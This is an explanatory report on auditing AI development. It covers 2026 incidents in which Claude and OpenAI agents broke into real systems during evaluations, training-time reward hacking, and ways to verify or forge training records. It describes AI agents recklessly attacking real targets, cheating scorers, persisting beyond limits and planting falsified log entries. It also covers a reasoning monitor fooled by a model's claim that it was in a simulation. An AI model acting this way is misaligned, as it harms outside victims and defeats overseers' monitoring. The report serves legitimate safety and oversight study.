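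In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another evaluation, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognized in its reasoning that the target was real.

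A simple check of the internet connection before each evaluation would probably have prevented all of this. Real-time monitoring might also have prevented it, as might instructions specifying which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company had spent months strengthening its other systems but had overlooked evaluations, especially those built by outside companies.

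In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models' written reasoning repeatedly treated the internet as simulated, so the attacks looked like honest mistakes. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

The new evidence came largely from rerunning the models. Researchers edited the evidence in the original transcript to make the internet look more real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points in that transcript. It acknowledged more possible harm but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed individual results from the run, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to identify a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted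 evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

The reruns also weakened the July report's case for some cautious optimism, which was that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped. On most reruns, the same model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic's usual pre-release audits had not revealed misbehavior this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, but Anthropic has now added one. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem safer, but all of them described the test as a simulation before acting, and this time they were right, so it remains uncertain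 how they would behave on the real internet.

### Faults that tests caught in time

Post-mortems usually omit cases where testing worked, but Anthropic has described a fault it caught during training. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning of its model Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to gain a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the exercises before continuing.

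In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and reviewed every exercise. More than 10 percent had problems, including broken tasks, faulty configuration and loopholes that allowed cheating. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so a better detector alone would not have solved the whole problem.

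This is some of the most direct evidence that testing an upstream stage finds real faults in a leading developer's pipeline. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those exercises would have damaged the finished model. But when it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed ones, the resulting model attacked simulated infrastructure far more readily than the original, which is consistent with the earlier reward hacking experiments.

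### In the weights or elsewhere

The table separates faults in the trained models from faults in what surrounded them. It covers the four failures but not missing tests or missed warnings. Including those would add to the right-hand column in the last two rows.

| Failure | Faults in the weights | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Sycophancy | None clearly established |
| Anthropic's servers | None | Three separate bugs |
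| Break-in at Hugging Face | Cheating, unauthorized cooperation, persistence beyond the permitted limits | Flaws in the package service, tasks that probably had no solution |
| Break-ins by Claude models | Biased reasoning, recklessness | Open internet connection, no stated limits on targets |

One failure came from the weights, one from the servers, and two from both. Counting individual faults would be less informative, because one person might count cheating and unauthorized cooperation as two faults while another counted them as one.

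The server bugs are the clearest case for testing beyond the model, since even a perfect model would have given bad answers. In the two series of break-ins, several faults combined to cause the harm, so removing one could have prevented it. Anthropic thinks none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. This is better evidence for having several independent checks than for every check being necessary. A sealed sandbox would also have left Mythos 5 just as reckless, and the same behavior could have appeared in another environment.

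The companies traced none of the four failures to poisoned or illegal training data, but this is little reassurance about the data stage. Backdoors activate rarely, the developer may never learn of a privacy violation, and someone investigating a server outage has no reason to look for either.

### The limits of post-mortems

Companies wrote most of these accounts about their own failures. They have the best access to the evidence, but also reasons to present a failure as unusual, understood and already repaired. They can also choose which documents to publish and when.

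The report by Wijk and colleagues is more independent, though OpenAI set its boundaries. The researchers took no payment and had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited them to events from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the training that produced the behavior, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

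They also had far too much material to read, because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though copies of that model had joined the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Even so, the outside report differs from OpenAI's in useful ways. OpenAI emphasizes that agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents' more important motive was to understand the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries, apparently tests of the technique, in about 7 percent of their transcripts. The two findings may concern different records, but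 someone who read only OpenAI's report wouldn't know about the possible conflict.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR has proposed that outsiders examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work. It expects a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

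These cases are also a selected sample, because each is available only because something went wrong, somebody noticed and a company published an account. Suppose nine in ten companies never check whether their test tasks have solutions. Even if the check were useless, about nine in ten incidents would happen at companies that had skipped it, and many post-mortems could name it as the missing test. To estimate how much the check helps, researchers would need to compare companies that use it with companies that don't, including those that had no incident.

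The published cases also do not show how many incidents occur, because the number Anthropic knew of depended on how thoroughly it searched. Anthropic found its first three only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

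Hindsight makes the missing test look easier to choose than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that caused no trouble, so the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off may seem more perceptive than they were. The June 27 alert came from an evaluation in which the agents' job was to hack, so suspicious activity was easier to dismiss as part of the exercise.

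The same problem affects claims about new safeguards. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior after the incident, so the claim may be weak evidence of what they would have caught in early July.

Anthropic published the results of running several of its safeguards on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was a simulation. Replaying old incidents can thus expose a weak safeguard, but passing shows only that a safeguard can catch failures its designers already knew about.

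## Records and proofs of how a model was made

Much of what outsiders know about the break-in at Hugging Face comes from records that OpenAI kept. Records matter even more for training, because nobody will repeat a leading developer's training run to check the developer's account. A repeat would be too expensive, and even two honest runs produce different weights if their random seeds differ. Outsiders therefore depend on evidence that the developer creates during training. Cryptographic proofs are very hard to fake, unlike written descriptions, which are easy to invent.

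### Documents, inventories, signatures and logs

Datasheets and model cards are the weakest evidence because they contain only the developer's own statements, which can be vague. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI's statement that its data comes from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers, but finds the exact methods "unclearly stated". One method on the Stanford researchers' list was using other models to generate data. An auditor worried about traits that pass from teacher to student models would need to know whether the developer had done this. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more isn't enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential and many need an expert to interpret.

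A component inventory, or *bill of materials*, lists what went into a product, including the base model, datasets and software libraries, with version numbers. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, every company that uses the component can check whether it has the faulty version. An inventory helps in cases like the application with the outdated FFmpeg software. But it can't reveal a component that the people who compiled it left out.

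A digital signature ties a claim to a particular file. The developer computes a hash of the model's weights and signs it with a secret key. The retailer hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the signed hash. If anyone has changed a single weight since the developer signed, the hashes won't match. Signed datasets work the same way. But a signature doesn't protect against a dishonest developer. Snoogle, the fictional company that sold a bank a backdoored loan model, could have signed that model.

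Tamper-evident logs extend this protection to a sequence of events. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters entry 500 also has to alter every later entry to hide the change. A developer who controls the whole log could still rewrite them all, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent hash. The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and auditable records of where data came from, but consider neither mature.

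### Rerunning chosen parts of a training run

A verifier can test a training record by repeating small parts of the run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by outside computing suppliers. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the order in which the model received its data, hashes of that data, and settings such as the size of each training step.
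2. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer trained from scratch, a statistical test shows whether the weights plausibly came from the declared random distribution. If the developer started from an existing model, it must supply a record for that model too.
4. The verifier chooses some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and trains on the same data in the same order until the next checkpoint.
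5. If the resulting weights are too far from the ones the developer saved, the record fails.

Jia and colleagues recommend checking the intervals in which the weights changed most. Honest training usually changes the weights in small steps, while a forger who joined parts of two unrelated runs would leave a large jump between them.

The method requires no change to training, but the developer has to store the checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take up 2,000 terabytes. The developer could save fewer, but then the verifier would have to rerun more training steps to check each interval.

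### Rounding errors and forged histories

Even an honest rerun of training rarely reproduces the saved weights exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences carry forward.

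The verifier therefore has to accept any result within some distance of the saved weights. Jia and colleagues note that the right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the interval between checkpoints. It has to be large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough not to leave room for forgery.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how a forger can exploit the tolerance. The forger starts with a finished model and its training data, invents a series of checkpoints very close together, and alters the data so that training on it barely changes the weights. Suppose the tolerance is 1 unit and neighboring checkpoints are 0.1 apart. The verifier's rerun ends almost where it began, about 0.1 from the next checkpoint, so the invented history passes. This takes less computing than honest training, which Jia and colleagues had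 argued a forger couldn't do.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for a training record. A record is *faithful* if running the declared work produces the claimed results, and *unique* if nobody could feasibly have produced a faithful record without doing that work. The forged history in this attack is close enough to faithful to pass, but it isn't unique. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that a successful forgery could appear to show that a model both was and was not trained on the same examples. A developer accused of using stolen articles could then present whichever history left them out.

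In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a check that needs less computation and that a verifier could apply to every part of a run. A language model briefly memorizes the data it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should predict the most recent batches unusually well. A forger who invented the order of the data would probably get this pattern wrong. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, note that the pattern can look right even if the developer secretly added data, and in their experiments the 2023 method couldn't reliably detect these additions.

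### Making the developer commit first

Anyone faking a model's training history needs time to do so after seeing the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a resulting shift toward *pre-commitment*, in which developers bind themselves to their data and the course of training before anyone checks them.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, combined this with random checks. The developer posts the full plan for a run to a public ledger, then a hash of its checkpoints after each pass through the data. Only after that does a random number, which nobody could have known earlier, determine which segments the verifier reruns. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attacks on a chatbot. If the developer faked a share *s* of the segments, *k* checks catch the fraud with probability

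1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

If a fifth of the run is fake, ten checks catch it 89 percent of the time.

SciCheck also examines statistics about the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the weights. These statistics can reveal heavy but not light tampering. If an attacker reverses the sign of a share *s* of the numbers in each gradient, their average is multiplied by 1 − 2*s*. One of SciCheck's main statistics depends on the square of that average, so it falls to 81 percent of its normal value when *s* is 5 percent and to 16 percent when *s* is 30 percent. Only rerunning segments caught a forger who copied the statistics from a genuine run.

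On three kinds of small neural network, the largest with about 500,000 parameters, SciCheck had F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 and wrongly rejected at most 4.4 percent of honest runs. Rerunning the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains a reference model to learn what an honest run looks like. For a leading commercial model, that would defeat the purpose of checking without retraining.

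Liu and Sharma's system is closer to practical use on language models. For every update to the weights, it writes a signed log entry with a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after. The state after one update must match the state before the next, so the developer can't quietly swap in other weights between them. The system then replays a random 1 percent of the updates.

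The fingerprint is computed by projecting the model's weights onto fixed random directions, which is fast enough to do at every update. Liu and Sharma prove that anyone who changes the weights without changing the fingerprint must alter many of them. They also tried to train a 100-million-parameter model to misbehave on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, and the check detected every attempt they report.

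For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, the system added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. Its detection rates closely matched the theory. The table applies the same arithmetic to a developer who adds undeclared data in some updates.

| Updates with undeclared data | Chance that replaying 1 percent of updates catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
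| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their backdoor. If a dishonest developer put one in each of 250 updates, the system would probably expose it. But one update to a large model can use thousands of documents, so the developer could put all 250 into a single update and escape detection 99 percent of the time. Neither experiment shows how well such a concentrated attack would work, because Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly through training, and Souly and colleagues did the same with most of their poisoned documents.

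The system also assumes that a developer who controls the computers can't tamper with the program that signs the log. Liu and Sharma scramble that program's code to protect it and call this an engineering assumption. The largest model they tested is hundreds of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

### Proofs without a rerun, and chips that sign

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows an auditor that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information or requiring the auditor to repeat the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every arithmetic step of a training update, and others that prove only one property of training, such as whether the developer added the noise it promised in order to protect people's privacy. In ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarizes, the developer first proves that its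 model came from a particular dataset, while keeping both secret. Auditors can later ask questions about the data, and the developer proves that its answers are correct.

These proofs require a lot of computation. According to Liu and Sharma, one system needs a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a single update to a trillion-parameter model could take about 28 hours. *OVIG* (2026) also describes current systems as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small set of weights.

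*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the computation needed by proving a narrower claim. The developer commits to the model's weights and proves that they reach a claimed score on a chosen set of texts. Such a proof can stop a company from inventing a score or computing it on different weights. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so it can't show where the model's abilities came from.

In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software or data it has loaded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that training chips occasionally record and sign a snapshot of the weights in their memory. A trusted data center could then rerun parts of the declared training and check whether they produce those snapshots. The paper estimated in June 2025 that such logging was one to five years away.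 Attestation makes it harder for the developer to lie, but everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer and its protection of the keys.

### A bad procedure, faithfully followed

A record or proof can show that a developer followed a procedure, but not that the procedure was good. Banerjee and Aarne describe how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. A perfect proof of training would still have passed verification, because DeepSeek would have trained on exactly the data it had collected.

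The same applies to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A replay would have confirmed that OpenAI rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, as it had intended. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar limit of SciCheck, which verifies that a run followed its posted plan but not how the researcher arrived at the plan.

Proof is still valuable against false claims. If a developer says it kept a benchmark's questions out of its training data, Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier test that claim. It could also expose a trainer who secretly added data. With a verified record, auditors know they are examining the right material, but they still have to find any faults in the declared data or the rewards.

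### Whether customers get the model that was audited

An auditor's report may describe a different model from the one customers use, because the supplier may have compressed the model to save money, fine-tuned it or replaced it. To detect this, the auditor collects many answers from each model and compares how often different answers appear. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because a language model gives varied answers to the same prompt.

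Suppose the audited model recommends a voucher in 40 percent of its replies to a complaint, and the served model does so in 30 percent. The auditor needs about 350 replies from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. Comparing whole texts across several prompts gives the auditor more information per reply.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test for statistical differences between the answers from two sources. They measure whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than answers from different sources do. They tried the test on models altered by compression, fine-tuning and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in generated text. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of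 Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, chance alone would account for only one or two.

A service can differ from the reference model without being worse. Even a match doesn't prove that the weights are identical, because two models that differ only in a backdoor will match unless a prompt contains the trigger. A supplier that recognized the test could also send those prompts to the audited model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof of each answer would rule out this substitution by tying the answer to weights that the supplier committed to earlier, but the supplier would have to compute a proof for every reply. For a closed model, the retailer also needs reference answers from the auditor or the developer.

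### What a fully open release adds

In a fully open release, outsiders can examine the data, code and checkpoints together. The main recent example is OLMo 3, a family of language models with up to 32 billion parameters that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025. Open-weight models such as Llama come without their training data, so researchers can't trace a fault to its source.

OLMoTrace, which matches a model's answers to its training text, depends on this kind of openness. Open data can also help explain puzzling results. In 2025, researchers found that some of Alibaba's Qwen models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random. One suspected cause was that test problems had leaked into the earlier training data, which outsiders couldn't inspect. The Allen Institute screened OLMo 3's training data for test questions, and anyone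 can search that data to check the screening. When the institute then trained OLMo 3 with random rewards, it found no such improvement. This fits the leakage explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two model families also differ in other ways.

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used it and nothing else. However, an outsider with the code, checkpoints, data order and enough chips can rerun part of the training, as Jia and colleagues proposed. Outsiders can't do this for the most capable commercial models because the developers keep those materials secret. Those models may also have faults that OLMo 3 doesn't.

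### Safety cases before training continues

Someone still has to argue that a training procedure is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from other industries where failures can kill people. A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For a training run, the claim that "the agents will not harm outsiders" might depend on the claim that "the agents cannot reach the internet", with the results of attacks on the sandbox as evidence.

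On September 28, 2026, two months after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety documentation be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

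According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to review training data with AI agents and by hand, penalize models that exploit their test environments, and have partly trained models attack the sandboxes under controlled conditions. Developers should also keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. A run would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a serious alert in time. Developers should also be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, which would require the kind of inventory described earlier.

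A safety case is unreliable if its evidence is weak. Before the July attack, OpenAI could have cited a sandbox that it had "tested and validated", and a reviewer who accepted this would have approved the evaluation. The proposal to keep attacking the sandbox with newer models addresses that particular weakness. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

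OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says that models should train without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to complement its safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data as their work requires. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other things, the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. This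 claim is about whether the training procedure was good, and testing it requires evidence from training that an auditor of the finished model would lack.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

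## Surveys of what is tested, disclosed and open to auditors

Few outsiders get the kind of access OpenAI has promised Apollo. Most depend on what developers choose to publish, so surveys of published information give a rough measure of how much of the pipeline the public can check. These surveys show large gaps at both ends of the pipeline. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting some evaluators see more, but on terms the companies largely set.

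### Thirteen developers and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Of its 100 indicators, 34 are upstream and cover data, computing resources and training methods, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 are downstream and cover its distribution, use and effects. The upstream indicators include one on how much data workers earn, where they live and what protections they have, and the downstream indicators include one on whether the developer discloses cases of misuse.

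The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

Developers disclosed the least about the upstream part of the pipeline, and their disclosures also varied the most there. The four most opaque topics were two upstream ones, training data and training compute, and two downstream ones, how people use the models and how the models affect the economy. Someone trying to trace a fault from the data to the customer would therefore have trouble getting information about either.

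Developers publish more about the tests they run on finished models, but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, the retailer can't tell whether a model's high score reflects ability or test answers in its training data.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't make a company open about the rest of its work. Among developers with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

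The overall average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. Changes in the Index may explain part of the fall, since it added harder questions about data and scored some companies for the first time. The newly scored companies don't account for the whole fall, because the scores of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI dropped by an average of 15.5 points. Mistral lost the most, 37 points. Companies had to submit reports to be scored in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect Mistral's information themselves, so its lower score may partly reflect less effort to take part. Other companies clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

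A transparency score measures how much a developer discloses, not how safe its models are. A developer could test its data carefully and publish nothing, or describe a poor test in great detail. The Index is most useful for showing what outsiders can't find out, such as which other models a developer used to build its own, or how heavily it compressed the version that customers receive.

### Where governance documents place the risks

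Rules and guidelines also concentrate on the later stages. An MIT analysis used a language model to classify the documents in AGORA, a collection of AI governance texts, by which of six stages they cover, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation, rather than when developers collect and process data.

Some risks, including security flaws, loss of privacy and poor reliability, appear at all six stages, while risks to society and risks specific to the most advanced models appear at fewer. MIT concludes that current governance favors downstream controls over early intervention, and recommends more attention to data collection.

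The counts are weaker evidence about what companies must do. A document may mention a risk without requiring anyone to test for it, and a rule about deployment can force developers to do work earlier in the pipeline. If a law forbids a chatbot to reveal personal information, for example, the developer has a reason to remove that information from the training data. It also makes sense to mention risks at deployment, since that is when many people first encounter them. The analysis shows where governance documents direct attention, but not whether that emphasis is a mistake.

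### From a pilot procedure to four levels of assurance

Auditors also need an agreed method for examining the earlier stages. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) proposed a procedure for auditing machine-learning systems and tried it on real projects at two organizations. Unlike the framework of Raji and colleagues, it was meant for both external and internal auditors, at any stage.

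It borrows three phases from the auditing of ordinary information systems:

1. In planning, the auditors map the system onto four steps: defining the task, managing the data, managing the model and deploying it. They select the relevant steps and assess the risks at each, using questions from a European Commission checklist.
2. In fieldwork, they collect documents and, where they have access, run experiments to check them. They test whether the system matches its specification, and can write tests of their own if the developer's have blind spots.
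3. In reporting, they compile the results and decide what should trigger another audit, such as a fixed date or use of the system in a new setting.

Auditing only selected steps keeps the work manageable, but auditors will miss any fault in a step they leave out. Writing tests for one system also makes audits harder to compare. Benbouzid and colleagues accepted that drawback because auditors who check a system only against its developer's definition of quality can't find what the developer forgot.

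In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves.

| Level | What the audit covers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system's properties, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for all leading developers |
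| AAL-2 | More of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The difference matters most for training. If an auditor has to accept the developer's account of how it trained a model, a dishonest developer, such as the fictional Snoogle, can describe an honest run instead of the real one. More access makes such a lie harder to maintain, but only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule it out. Brundage and colleagues think that even a good audit should list the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings should lapse automatically when those conditions change.

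### Outside evaluation before embedding

Most third-party assessments in early 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators who got further access usually did so under individual contracts, whose terms were rarely public. The developer could strongly influence when the work happened, what it covered and what the evaluators published.

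Outside evaluators were particularly short of time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, fewer than most evaluators get, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often receive only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Two weeks is enough time to attack the finished model, but hardly enough to trace an odd result to a training exercise and then check the explanation with the engineers who wrote the exercise.

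Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator who refuses poor terms gets no access, while the company can choose someone else or release the model anyway. Evaluators are also scarce. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, counts a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide.

The break-in at Hugging Face came too early for any pre-release test to catch, which strengthened the case for starting tests sooner. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks depend on a company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which a tester can't examine by questioning a model.

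### The September commitments

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. The evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its risk teams' and the right to publish. Altman's promise of employee-like access at OpenAI was a response to this proposal. Later that month, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

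CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public. METR is in the top tier and has similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio began in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the first review.

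The table shows what each of OpenAI's four assessors was due to examine, along with the two Anthropic arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture or customer data |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
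| Apollo | OpenAI | Whether training rewards subversion, and whether models attempt it | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
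| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These assignments cover earlier stages of the pipeline than a test of a finished model does. According to thezvi, METR can sample several checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run, read training transcripts and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. It can also set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge whether OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such a review might have been useful before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

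OpenAI's pilots still leave much of the pipeline uncovered. None of them is mainly about how the company gathers its pre-training data or about the products its customers build. OpenAI has reasonably concentrated this first phase on training and internal use, where its recent failures occurred.

METR's position at Anthropic goes beyond what Brundage and colleagues described in January as the peak of practice, and looks closer to AAL-2. METR has much more non-public information and can examine the company's practices as well as its models. Its position is still far from AAL-4, because an evaluator who relies on the company's own systems for evidence can't rule out that someone has hidden something.

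### How much like an employee?

Many researchers thought OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation.

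That rule could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. For example, an engineer who thinks managers ignored a warning may not want to repeat that warning once OpenAI has joined the discussion. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak with more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues more broadly that OpenAI controls much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

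Documents can't make up for limited access to people. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody else can properly audit that role's work. By that standard, six people would struggle to cover one leading developer, however much access they had.

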